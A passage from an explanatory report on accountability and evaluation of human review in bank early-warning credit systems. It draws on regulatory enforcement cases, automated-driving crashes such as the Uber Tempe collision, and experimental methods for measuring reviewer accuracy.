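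Borrowers have these protections because a firm that a bank classifies as fraudulent cannot borrow from regulated lenders until five years after it has repaid the money. The Reserve Bank links the right to reply to a 2023 judgment of India's Supreme Court. The right applies only to fraud classifications, so an Indian wholesaler whose bank cut its overdraft could not rely on it.

When a bank finds fraud, it must examine whether its own staff were at fault. At state-owned banks, an outside advisory board examines the role of officials at every level, including those who have since left, in cases of 30 million rupees or more. If the case involves the chief executive, the audit committee starts the inquiry and the chief executive stays out of the meetings. Banks may also write contracts that hold outside firms accountable for wilful negligence that contributes to a fraud, and they report those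 firms to an industry body that circulates a list of names.

None of this would apply to the analyst who closed the manufacturer's warning, because there was no fraud. State-owned banks have separate government guidelines for examining staff after ordinary loans go bad.

### What regulators have punished

Enforcement cases give a better idea of who gets blamed. One of the cases closest to early warning is that of Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending at the British bank HBOS before its rescue in 2008. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, fined him £500,000 in 2012 and banned him from senior roles in finance. It found, among other failings, that he had not taken reasonable care to ensure that his division properly managed large loans showing signs of stress. It publicly censured the bank but did not fine it.

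Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm, could not cover its losses on share price bets that the bank had financed. An investigation that the bank commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss found that business managers and risk staff had both failed to act on numerous warning signs, including large and persistent breaches of the bank's own exposure limits. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank £87 million and the Federal Reserve fined it $268.5 million.

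By then Credit Suisse had taken action against 23 of its own employees, dismissed nine of them and recovered or cancelled about $70 million in pay. An employer can act faster than a regulator and against more junior staff, and it doesn't have to show that anyone broke a regulatory rule.

Senior managers can be fined for failing to check that a supplier is ready. Carlos Abarca was chief information officer at the British bank TSB in 2018, when it moved customers to a new computer system and many of them lost access to their accounts. The supplier, a sister company, had built and run the system. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 because he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. A chief risk officer who accepts a vendor's claim of 95% recall without testing it takes a similar risk.

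These cases all concern harm to banks or their depositors and account holders. Enforcement has been much weaker over the treatment of small business borrowers. After the 2008 crisis, Royal Bank of Scotland moved thousands of struggling firms into its Global Restructuring Group, and an independent review for the Financial Conduct Authority found widespread inappropriate treatment. In 2018 the Authority concluded that it couldn't discipline the bank, largely because most commercial lending was outside its rules. The bank set aside about £400 million for refunds and complaints. The Senior Managers regime, which began in 2016, would probably give the Authority more power over individual executives today, but the wholesaler's best hope would still be a complaint against the bank.

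These cases suggest that regulators are more likely to pursue a bank or a senior executive over a weak process than to pursue an analyst over one bad judgement, although none of them was mainly about an automated early warning system.

### What an analyst can be blamed for

In the two examples, a thorough investigation would put different questions to each person:

| Who | The manufacturer's dismissed warning | The wholesaler's cut limit |
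|---|---|---|
| Board | Did it ask how often dismissed warnings came before a default? | Did it approve a policy of cutting limits without hearing from the borrower? |
| Senior manager | Why could a relationship manager's word close a warning? | Did analysts have time to check the orders? |
| Model owner | Did the warning show how unusual the fall in income was? | Did analysts know that the software often misreads news about customers? |
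| Validator | Did anyone test what happened after warnings reached staff? | Did the tests include articles about a borrower's customers? |
| Analyst | Why did she accept the explanation without evidence? | Why did she report a guess as a fact? |
| Vendor | Did the software work as the contract promised? | Did it disclose the weakness before the sale? |

The relationship manager should also be questioned. If he knew in June that the customer had left, he misled the analyst, which is more serious than being wrong about a seasonal dip.

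In Britain, a regulator can take action directly against an analyst because conduct rules cover almost everyone who works at a bank, except support staff such as receptionists and cleaners. The rules require analysts to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. A regulator is unlikely to bring a case against an analyst for closing a warning after a poor phone call, but might do so if the analyst invented the call.

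Most analysts are at greater risk of discipline from their employer. A bank can discipline an analyst much more easily for breaking a written procedure than for making a wrong prediction. If the procedure required a document before the analyst closed the warning about the manufacturer, she broke it. If it required only an explanation, she did what the bank asked, and the senior manager who approved the procedure is more accountable than she is.

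Bad outcomes alone are weak evidence against an analyst, because even skilled analysts will dismiss warnings about some firms that later deteriorate. It would be fairer to compare her dismissals with her colleagues' and read her notes on a sample of the warnings she dismissed, including some where the borrower recovered.

The reviewer's best protection is a record she made at the time, including what she could not find out. If she tells her manager in writing that 18 minutes is too short to call borrowers, the manager has to add staff, cut the number of warnings or accept the risk.

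## What cars with human operators show about blame

Few published cases concern credit analysts who dismissed an automated warning, but investigators and courts have spent years on cases in which drivers failed to correct an automated car. Analysts and drivers both have to catch a machine's mistakes, and some writers on banking have borrowed ideas from the car industry.

*Driverless Cars, and the Prospect of Level 5 Automation in Banking* (Hughes, 2019) compared lending with the levels that engineers use to describe automated driving. A card issuer might automatically approve an applicant with a credit score of 820, reject one with 590 and refer one with 680 to a person. Hughes, an economist at Moody's Analytics, called this Level 3 and argued that consumer lenders had worked this way for decades. A lender whose model could also decide the middle cases would reach Level 4, at which a car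 drives itself in good weather. At Level 5, the model would also have to handle the equivalent of a snowy road, which for Hughes meant a recession or a sudden change in the law or in consumers' tastes.

Hughes doubted that anyone would fully trust Level 5 in finance, because recessions are rare and no two are alike. A model trained on the 2008 crisis has data from only one recession, and the high-inflation recession of the early 1980s was a different kind. This is a good argument against trusting the model, but a weaker one for trusting people, since Hughes himself had worked through only three recessions. Khoei's study of American car loans supports Hughes's doubt, because the automated loans did worse in the pandemic.

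Rayside, Huang and Kapur (2020), a software engineer at the University of Waterloo and two students, took the comparison much more literally in *An Engineering View of Regulating AI in Canada's Financial Institutions*. They copied the US government's voluntary guidance on automated vehicles and replaced the automotive terms, so that "driver" became "operator" and test-track trials became tests on historical data. They acknowledged that they knew little about finance and left readers to work out what a "crash" would mean for a bank. Most of the guidance still made sense, because much of it is ordinary engineering practice for any complex system.

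### Levels, operating conditions and a safe stop

The levels come from SAE International, a professional body for engineers. The early warning examples here are illustrations, and the match is loose.

| Level | What the car does | Early warning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives alerts at most; the driver drives | An analyst reads accounts with no model |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Software calculates ratios for the analyst |
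| 2 | Steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | The system raises a warning and proposes a response; the analyst checks both |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions, but a person must take over when asked | The system closes ordinary warnings and passes difficult ones to an analyst |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and can reach a safe state without help | The system handles small borrowers and stops its own automatic actions when data fails |
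| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | The system interprets every warning in any economy |

A level describes a feature, so one car can have features at several levels. A bank could likewise automate standard letters at Level 4 and cuts in credit limits at Level 2. The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver must watch constantly, while a Level 3 driver may look away but must be ready when the car signals them to take over. Problems start when an employer pays someone to do one of these jobs but relies on them to do the other.

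Levels 3 and 4 depend on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is built to work. For a car, these might be dry roads in one city at up to 45 miles per hour. For an early warning system, they would include the kinds of borrower, the data and the state of the economy. Rayside and colleagues add the training data to the definition and want regular reviews of whether it still matches the market.

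A borrower can leave the model's domain even when the economy stays the same. If the parts manufacturer moved its main account to another bank, its lender would see little income and an overdraft that hardly changed. The model might give it a poor score for the missing income or a good one for the steady overdraft, but neither would be a good measure of its credit risk. The bank could limit the domain to firms that receive most of their income through its accounts, and have the system check this before it scores a firm.

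When a car leaves its domain, it should fall back to a minimal risk condition, usually by handing control to a person who is ready or by stopping safely. Similarly, an early warning system could stop closing warnings, leave credit limits unchanged and send the affected borrowers to an analyst. But a borrower's debt can still grow during the wait. If the manufacturer has drawn €120,000 of its €200,000 limit when the system stops, it can draw another €80,000 before an analyst reads its file. The bank therefore needs a deadline for the handover as well as a safe setting for the software.

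The Waterloo guidance also suggests checking that the operator is ready to take over and recording whether the operator or the system was in control before a failure. Both issues mattered a great deal in the best-known death involving an automated test car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

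The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had trained its operators to expect people to cross the road outside crosswalks, but it had not programmed the software to account for this.

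The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. Vasquez got no alert when this pause began. One sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she turned the wheel too late.

Until about a second before the crash, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had spent roughly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash.

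An early warning system can lose a borrower's history much as Uber's software lost Herzberg's. Suppose an analyst dismisses the manufacturer's June warning as seasonal, and in August the firm triggers a different type of warning by spending four days over its limit. If the system opens a new case without showing the old one, the next analyst sees only a small breach around payday. It would be harsh to blame her for not recognizing it as the latest sign of a decline that began in March.

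### How one person became the last safeguard

Several of Uber's decisions had left the car depending on Vasquez. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

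Uber had also removed the second employee from each car about five months earlier. A new tablet made it easier to log unusual events, so one person could do both jobs and the company could run more cars. The change left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she picked up a phone.

Cameras in the cars recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017 and had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times.

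Each decision had a practical reason, and each was easier to defend if the operator was paying attention. A credit department can gradually get into the same position. It lowers the threshold because analysts will filter out the false warnings, then drops the second reader because the summaries have improved, and then stops sampling dismissed warnings because the analysts are experienced. Every step relies on the same analysts, who now have less time for each warning.

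The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate protection against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency investigates accidents to prevent further ones and does not decide who is legally at fault.

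Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on her personal phone, and argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*.

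Investigators could check what Vasquez said against the car's records. She told them she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. A bank's records could likewise support or contradict what an analyst says. The system should keep a record of what appears on her screen, so that the bank can check if she says the account history did not load.

### The moral crumple zone

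A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies this metaphor to people who work with automated systems. When a system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even with little control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators made bad decisions partly because their instruments gave them poor information. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging.

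The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can count only as the pilot's failure. A bank creates the same problem if it validates its model but never tests whether analysts can use the output. After a missed default, the bank can produce a report showing that the model worked, which leaves the analyst as the only apparent explanation for the loss.

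Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Elish wrote after the Tempe police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but before the full accident findings and Vasquez's guilty plea. Vasquez had more control than the term implies, since she could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber controlled the software, staffing and supervision, and Vasquez was the only one who faced a criminal charge. She deserved some of the blame, but the outcome still let Uber off lightly.

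Elish also gives a case in which the operator was not blamed. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a dramatic accident, when reporters need an explanation quickly. The technicians also had no way to know that the machine had failed.

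### A jury divides the blame

In 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and the car's manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot through Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee should have been watching the road.

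The jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla because the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable the driver's inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The driver, McGee, had already settled with the victims' side. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The other $200 million of the $243 million verdict was punitive damages, a penalty for Tesla's conduct.

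In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that no defect in the car did (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Benavides' estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla and objects to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

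The verdict is not yet settled law, because the appeal court could still reverse it. But I think the jury reasoned sensibly in leaving most of the blame with McGee while also holding Tesla responsible for making his mistake more likely. A bank behaves a little as the jury found Tesla did if it tells analysts its system is nearly always right, displays a confident explanation in large type and then disciplines the analyst who believed it. Because the analyst is an employee, not a customer, she would be more likely to raise this in a disciplinary hearing than in a claim for damages.

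### Moving liability away from the person in the seat

The United Kingdom has tried to settle who is to blame before accidents happen. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching it, ready to step in immediately. The Uber car in Tempe would have failed this test because its safety depended on an operator doing that.

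While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence because of how the car drives. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for the driving and faces regulatory penalties if it is unsafe. The user keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and being fit to drive. If the car signals the user to take over, it must give them enough time to do so, and once that time has passed the user is responsible for the driving again.

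An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. The insurer pays an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or the user made the mistake. The government has planned to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will divide blame in a hard case.

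A bank could adopt the same division. If it has approved the system to close warnings on small borrowers, the executive who gave that approval should answer for those closures, not the analyst on duty. The analyst becomes responsible once the system passes her a case, provided she has enough time and can see why it reached her. The wholesaler would benefit from the compensation rule too. It could ask the bank to compensate it for a mistaken cut, and the bank could dispute responsibility with its analyst, vendor and credit committee afterwards.

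Robotaxis have no human driver in the car. In February 2026, an executive of Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, told a US Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff worked in the Philippines. Senators worried about safety and security. Waymo replied that these employees respond to requests from the cars and offer guidance but do not drive them.

Suppose a robotaxi stops at some traffic cones and sends a remote worker camera images so she can say whether the lane is closed. She wrongly answers that it is open, and the car hits a barrier. She made a mistake, but the company chose which images she saw, how long she had and whether the car would check her answer against its own sensors. A relationship manager who gets a one-line question about the wholesaler is in a similar position. If the question is only "Is this seasonal?" and clicking "yes" closes the warning,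 the bank has asked him to take responsibility for a conclusion without showing him the evidence. He should be accountable for his answer only in light of the question and the evidence available to him, and the bank should be accountable for how it used that answer.

### How far the comparison holds for a credit analyst

The strongest similarity is inattention. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and an analyst who has read hundreds of accurate summaries may similarly stop checking them. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which agrees with research on automation bias and complacency. Both fields also have unclear handovers. When the system marks a warning "low priority" and leaves it in an analyst's queue, it may be impossible to tell later whether anyone was supposed to read it.

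In both fields, blame can also fall on the last person to act, because that person's mistake is the easiest to describe. It is simpler to say that a reviewer closed the warning than to explain that someone chose the threshold two years earlier, a data feed was missing and the queue had grown by 20%.

The largest difference between the two cases is time. Vasquez needed to react within seconds, while the analyst reviewing the manufacturer had 45 minutes for the review and eight months before the missed instalment. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly when an automated car fails. An analyst can rarely use that defence. This one could have asked for a document, waited two days for it and consulted a colleague. Her defence would have to be about her whole queue of warnings, because a bank that leaves 18 minutes for each one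 takes away most of the time that a borrower's slow decline would otherwise allow.

The harm from a warning is also slower and easier to dispute than the Uber crash, where nobody doubted that the car had hit Herzberg. If the manufacturer defaults, the bank may never know whether earlier action would have saved the loan. If the wholesaler loses an order after a cut, the bank can argue that it would have lost the order anyway. The Therac-25 case suggests that slow harm gives investigators time to look beyond the operator, but that case eventually led to lawsuits and newspaper coverage. A €200,000 loan loss usually leads only to an internal memo, often written by the people who chose the model and the staffing.

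Investigators in Tempe could drive the same car down the same road at night and measure when a driver would have seen a pedestrian. A bank can run a similar test by giving the manufacturer's file, as it looked in June, to several analysts who don't know what happened next. If most of them also close the warning, the original analyst's mistake was ordinary, and the bank should review the file and the procedure before examining her conduct.

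Finally, the bank both employs the reviewer and bears the loss on the loan. Uber's mistakes killed a stranger, whereas a bank that misses the manufacturer's decline mainly hurts itself. It has a financial reason to find the true cause, because blaming the analyst will not recover the €200,000. Individual managers may still prefer to blame the analyst, since a careless analyst embarrasses them less than a bad system they approved. A mistaken cut in the wholesaler's limit is much closer to the Tempe crash, because it harms an outsider who had no say in how the bank designed its reviews. The comparison with cars is therefore more useful for mistaken warnings than for missed ones.

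### What each side can take from it

Supporters of process oversight can point to what Uber changed after the crash. It kept the history of every object the car detected, left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the pause before hard braking, put a second person back in the car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away. In Uber's simulation, later software braked more than four seconds before the original point of impact and avoided Herzberg. These changes protected people around every car in the fleet, which replacing Vasquez with a more careful operator would not have done.

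The Tempe crash is evidence against having an analyst approve finished conclusions all day while the bank relies on her to notice the rare bad one. Vasquez had a similar job, watching a system that almost never needed her. The crash is not a reason for analysts to stop interpreting warnings, because an analyst who calls the wholesaler about its spring orders is doing the work herself.

Supporters of interpretation can also cite the evidence on lost skills. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft, and Elish cites research showing that skills fade when automation takes over. If the system handles every ordinary warning, analysts will see fewer healthy firms and may become worse at recognising one. Rayside and colleagues recommend extensive training in simulated bad conditions, like the training pilots receive. A bank could give analysts cases from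 past recessions, though it would have to pay for their time.

Driverless cars don't prove that a credit system is ready to work alone. A carmaker usually learns of a crash the same day, while a bank may wait a year to find out that its system wrongly closed a warning. Even if the two systems were equally good, the bank would need much longer to establish that its system could safely work without an analyst.

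## How a bank can test whether human review helps

It is hard for a bank to judge a warning by what happens over the following year, because by then the bank has usually acted on it. Suppose the bank puts the parts manufacturer on the watchlist in June and agrees to smaller instalments, and the firm is still trading the next summer. The smaller instalments may have saved the firm, or the warning may have been false and the firm never needed them.

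Medical researchers have the same problem. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) explains that once a patient has had a treatment, nobody can know how that patient would have done with a different one. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) applies this to alert systems. A hospital wants to know what happens once staff respond to alerts, but the test data usually come from a time when no alerts went out. Similarly, a bank that tests its model on old records can estimate how many failing firms the model would have flagged, but not how many the bank would then have rescued.

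### What the 80% figure leaves open

The regional bank in the Financial Stability Board's report said that over 80% of its at-risk small businesses avoided default after it contacted them. So fewer than 20% defaulted. The effect of the contact is a difference between two rates, and the bank published only the second:

effect of contact = share that would have defaulted without it − share that defaulted with it

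The published figure is compatible with three different effects of the bank's contact with the firms. If 60% of the firms would have defaulted without help, the bank saved about 40 in every 100. If 25% would have, it saved about five in every 100. If only 15% would have, the bank may have pushed some sound firms into default, for example by cutting their credit.

Rescuing flagged firms also lowers measured recall. If a system flags 95 of 100 firms heading for default and the bank rescues 76 of those flagged, the remaining defaults are 19 flagged firms and the five the system missed. Measured recall is then 19 out of 24, or 79%, although the system caught 95% of the firms heading for default. The regional bank reported recall above 95% even after its rescues, so either its model was exceptionally good or the contact saved fewer firms than the 80% suggests.

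### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when a decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links this to verification bias in medicine, where doctors give the definitive test only to certain patients, so their estimates of a diagnosis's accuracy can be wrong. An analyst who investigates only the warnings she believes creates the same bias. If she dismisses a warning, the bank will notice if the firm defaults but may never learn that it nearly failed.

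The warnings that analysts confirm are harder to assess, because the bank's action may prevent the predicted deterioration. Suppose analysts confirm 250 warnings, the bank acts on all of them and 60 of the firms still deteriorate. If the bank's action never makes a firm worse, between 60 and 250 of those warnings were right, so precision is between 24% and 100%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the problem gets worse when the decision-maker knew things that the data leave out. For some error measures, the data then give only a range of possible values. Getting a single value requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision was unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails when an analyst has phoned the business owner and not recorded what she learned.

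### Recording the analyst's view before the score

If analysts already write down their view before they see the score, the bank can also ask them to estimate the risk before and after seeing it. The bank then has three forecasts for each warning: the model's, the analyst's first and the analyst's final one. Experiments often use this two-stage arrangement, according to *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025). In that study, participants first judged loan applications without an AI's help.

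Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomized experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small firms. Over four months, they randomly assigned loan applications in eight branches to three groups. In the first group, the credit committee never saw the applicant's credit score. In the second, it saw the score from the start, and in the third, it saw the score only after making an interim decision. Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. Having a score reduced that share by more than 40%.

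In the group that decided first, about three quarters of the improvement came before the committee saw the score. Members apparently made better use of what they already knew because they expected to see a score afterwards. An analyst's first estimate therefore doesn't measure how she would perform if the bank had no model.

The committees almost never changed their interim decisions after seeing the score. The score used only information already in the file, so it may have added little, but people may also be reluctant to change a view they have just recorded. Few changes after the score appears therefore do not show that a bank's analysts are free of automation bias.

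### Logging overrides and comparing analysts

Article 172 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), part of the EU's capital rules, requires a bank to record who was responsible for each override of its own credit ratings and to analyse the results for each person. ICO's *Human review*, an audit guide from Britain's data protection regulator, adds that a log of overrides should give the reasons.

A bank that does the same for dismissed warnings should interpret individual results with care. If five analysts each dismiss 80 warnings, and an average of six firms per analyst later deteriorate, one analyst could have ten and another three through luck alone. The analyst with ten may also have had harder cases. The bank can fix that problem by assigning warnings at random, but luck will still affect the results.

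Researchers have also used random assignment to study courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study that used randomly assigned cases to examine when judges overrode an algorithm. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to learn about outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved, since one judge may grant bail where another would refuse it.

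Suppose a lenient analyst dismisses 280 of 400 randomly assigned warnings, and 28 of those firms deteriorate. A stricter colleague dismisses 200 of another 400, and 12 deteriorate. If the lenient analyst would have dismissed every warning the stricter one did, the extra 80 dismissals include about 16 deteriorating firms, or 20%. The bank can thus estimate how often firms deteriorate after the lenient analyst dismisses warnings that the stricter one would confirm, without deliberately withholding action from any borrower. The calculation fails if the analysts differ in which kinds of firm worry them as well as in how strict they are.

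### Inserting old cases with known results

A bank can measure accuracy much faster with old cases. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper gave 206 Indian loan officers real applications that a lender had already processed. The officers saw only the information the lender had at the time. Each set of six files contained four loans that performed, one that went bad and one application the lender had rejected, which matched the mix officers said they saw at work.

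The officers made the correct decision 64% of the time and found bad loans much harder to identify than good ones. If a correct decision meant approving the four good loans and rejecting the other two, an officer who approved everything would have scored 67%. Yet the officers' lending was profitable. A bank that inserts old warnings should therefore count missed borrowers and false alarms separately, and assign a cost to each.

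The bank should also choose old cases in which it took no action, because any help it gave may have changed the outcome. The test covers only part of the analyst's job. She can read the garden furniture wholesaler's old account data, but she can't phone the owner as she would have at the time. This hardly mattered in the Indian experiment, because the officers who approve such loans never meet the customer, but in early warning the phone call is the main argument for having an analyst.

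### A second blind review

A second analyst who re-examines a sample of dismissed warnings should not know the first verdict. The sample has to include some confirmed warnings, or she will know that every warning in it was dismissed. Reviewing 100 dismissed warnings and 50 confirmed ones would take about 113 hours and cost €9,000.

The second analyst may be wrong too, so the bank still has to compare both verdicts with what happens to the firm. Disagreement can also signal risk. In the Indian experiment, more than 100 officers rated each loan, and Cole and colleagues found that the loans the officers disagreed about most were more likely to default. A bank could send disputed warnings to a third person or call those borrowers first. Two analysts who agree may both have missed the same problem, especially if both rely on the same relationship manager.

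### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the system scores every borrower and stores its recommendations without showing them to anyone. The bank can then compare what analysts did unaided with what the model would have recommended. A bank can also test a possible replacement for its current model this way. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently beat the existing, simpler one. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

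A silent run can't measure how analysts would respond to the model's output, because they don't see it. If a hidden score shows that a firm is about to fail, it would also be hard to defend letting the borrower fail to preserve the test. The bank should therefore decide beforehand which scores are serious enough to reveal, although each score it reveals removes a case from the comparison.

### Randomising who sees the score

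Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to compare a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone in one experiment. The experiment randomises whether the person sees the AI's recommendation, and a person always makes the final decision. They applied the method to their own trial of a risk score that American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. According to *Man and machine*, that trial was the first randomised field trial of such scores in court.

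If the same person sees the score in some cases and not in others, though, she may apply what she learns from the scored cases to the rest. This happened in Colombia. In the first month, committees reached a decision more often when they had a score than when they didn't, by about 8 percentage points. By the third month the gap had disappeared, and Paravisini and Schoar concluded that committees had learned to guess the score from the file. The researchers found no significant effect on defaults when they compared applications, but when they compared whole branches, they found that scores had reduced defaults and made lending more profitable.

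In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to an algorithm. They show that randomising case by case gives biased results when reviewers grow more trusting, get tired of alerts or gradually learn when the algorithm is right. They propose assigning each reviewer to a schedule instead, so that some always see the output, some never do, and the rest start or stop seeing it at different times.

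| Comparison on the same date | What the bank learns |
|---|---|
| Analysts who always had the score and analysts who never did | The overall effect of showing it |
| Analysts seeing it for the first time and analysts who never did | The effect before habits form |
| Analysts who always had it and analysts seeing it for the first time | Whether long use makes reviews better or worse |
| Analysts who have just lost it and analysts who never had it | Whether using it has weakened or improved their own skills |

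The last comparison would test whether analysts lose their skills when software does the ordinary work. But this design needs many analysts, so only several banks together, or a bank much larger than the one in the earlier example, could run it. In that example, all 650 reviews take 488 hours a year, less than a third of one full-time job.

### Randomising review and the timing of contact

To find out whether review helps borrowers, the bank has to vary the review. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar field experiment with a large European savings bank. The experiment compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice produced jointly by people and an AI, to see whether the human involvement benefited customers.

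Even a good trial can leave the reason for its result unclear. In the Credit2B experiment, there were fewer late payments among suppliers who could adjust the recommended limit, and Costello and colleagues attributed this to the suppliers' judgement. *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, explores whether the adjustment slider helped partly by drawing suppliers' attention to their credit limits.

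A bank can separate these explanations by randomly assigning small borrowers with ordinary warnings to three groups. In the first, the system sends its standard letter with no human review. In the second, an analyst also reads the file. In the third, an analyst reads the file and calls the owner. If the second group does as well as the third, careful reading is enough. If only the third group does better than the first, the benefit comes from information that was not in the file.

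Randomising which owners get a call would mean that some miss one that might have helped them, so the bank should first consider randomising only the timing. If its analysts can't call everyone in the first week, some owners will have to wait, and choosing them at random is at least as fair as calling in alphabetical order. The bank should exclude any firm in urgent trouble and help any owner who asks. It should never randomise cuts in credit limits. The manufacturer could reasonably have been included in June, but not in August, when it was over its limit around payday. A timing test measures the benefit of calling earlier, which is probably smaller than the benefit of calling at all.

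These trials are slow. Suppose a call reduces the share of flagged firms that deteriorate from 25% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the bank needs about 1,100 firms in each group. At 650 warnings a year, a trial with two groups would take more than three years, and one with three groups about five. The bank could get an earlier but less reliable answer by measuring overdraft use three months after the warning.

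### What 400 dismissed warnings are worth

Suppose the bank now trusts its figures for the earlier example of 10,000 borrowers, and analysts dismiss 400 of the 650 warnings, including 30 of the 160 correct ones.

| | Acting on every warning | Acting after review |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers the bank acts on | 650 | 250 |
| Deteriorating borrowers among them | 160 | 130 |
| Precision | 25% | 52% |
| Recall, out of 200 deteriorating borrowers | 80% | 65% |

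With human review, the bank avoids 370 needless interventions at healthy firms but misses 30 more deteriorating ones, which is about 12 interventions avoided for each additional miss. Before labour costs, review therefore saves money only if missing a deteriorating firm costs less than about 12 needless interventions.

The 650 reviews also cost €39,000, so the full condition is:

cost of a missed borrower < (370 × cost of a needless intervention − €39,000) ÷ 30

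The answer depends heavily on what the bank does after a warning. The costs here are illustrations and include harm to the borrower:

| Response | Cost when needless | Review pays if a missed borrower costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| A call and a request for recent accounts | €50 | It never pays |
| Watchlist entry and a demand for collateral | €1,000 | About €11,000 |
| A limit cut that loses a sound firm an order | €5,000 | About €60,000 |

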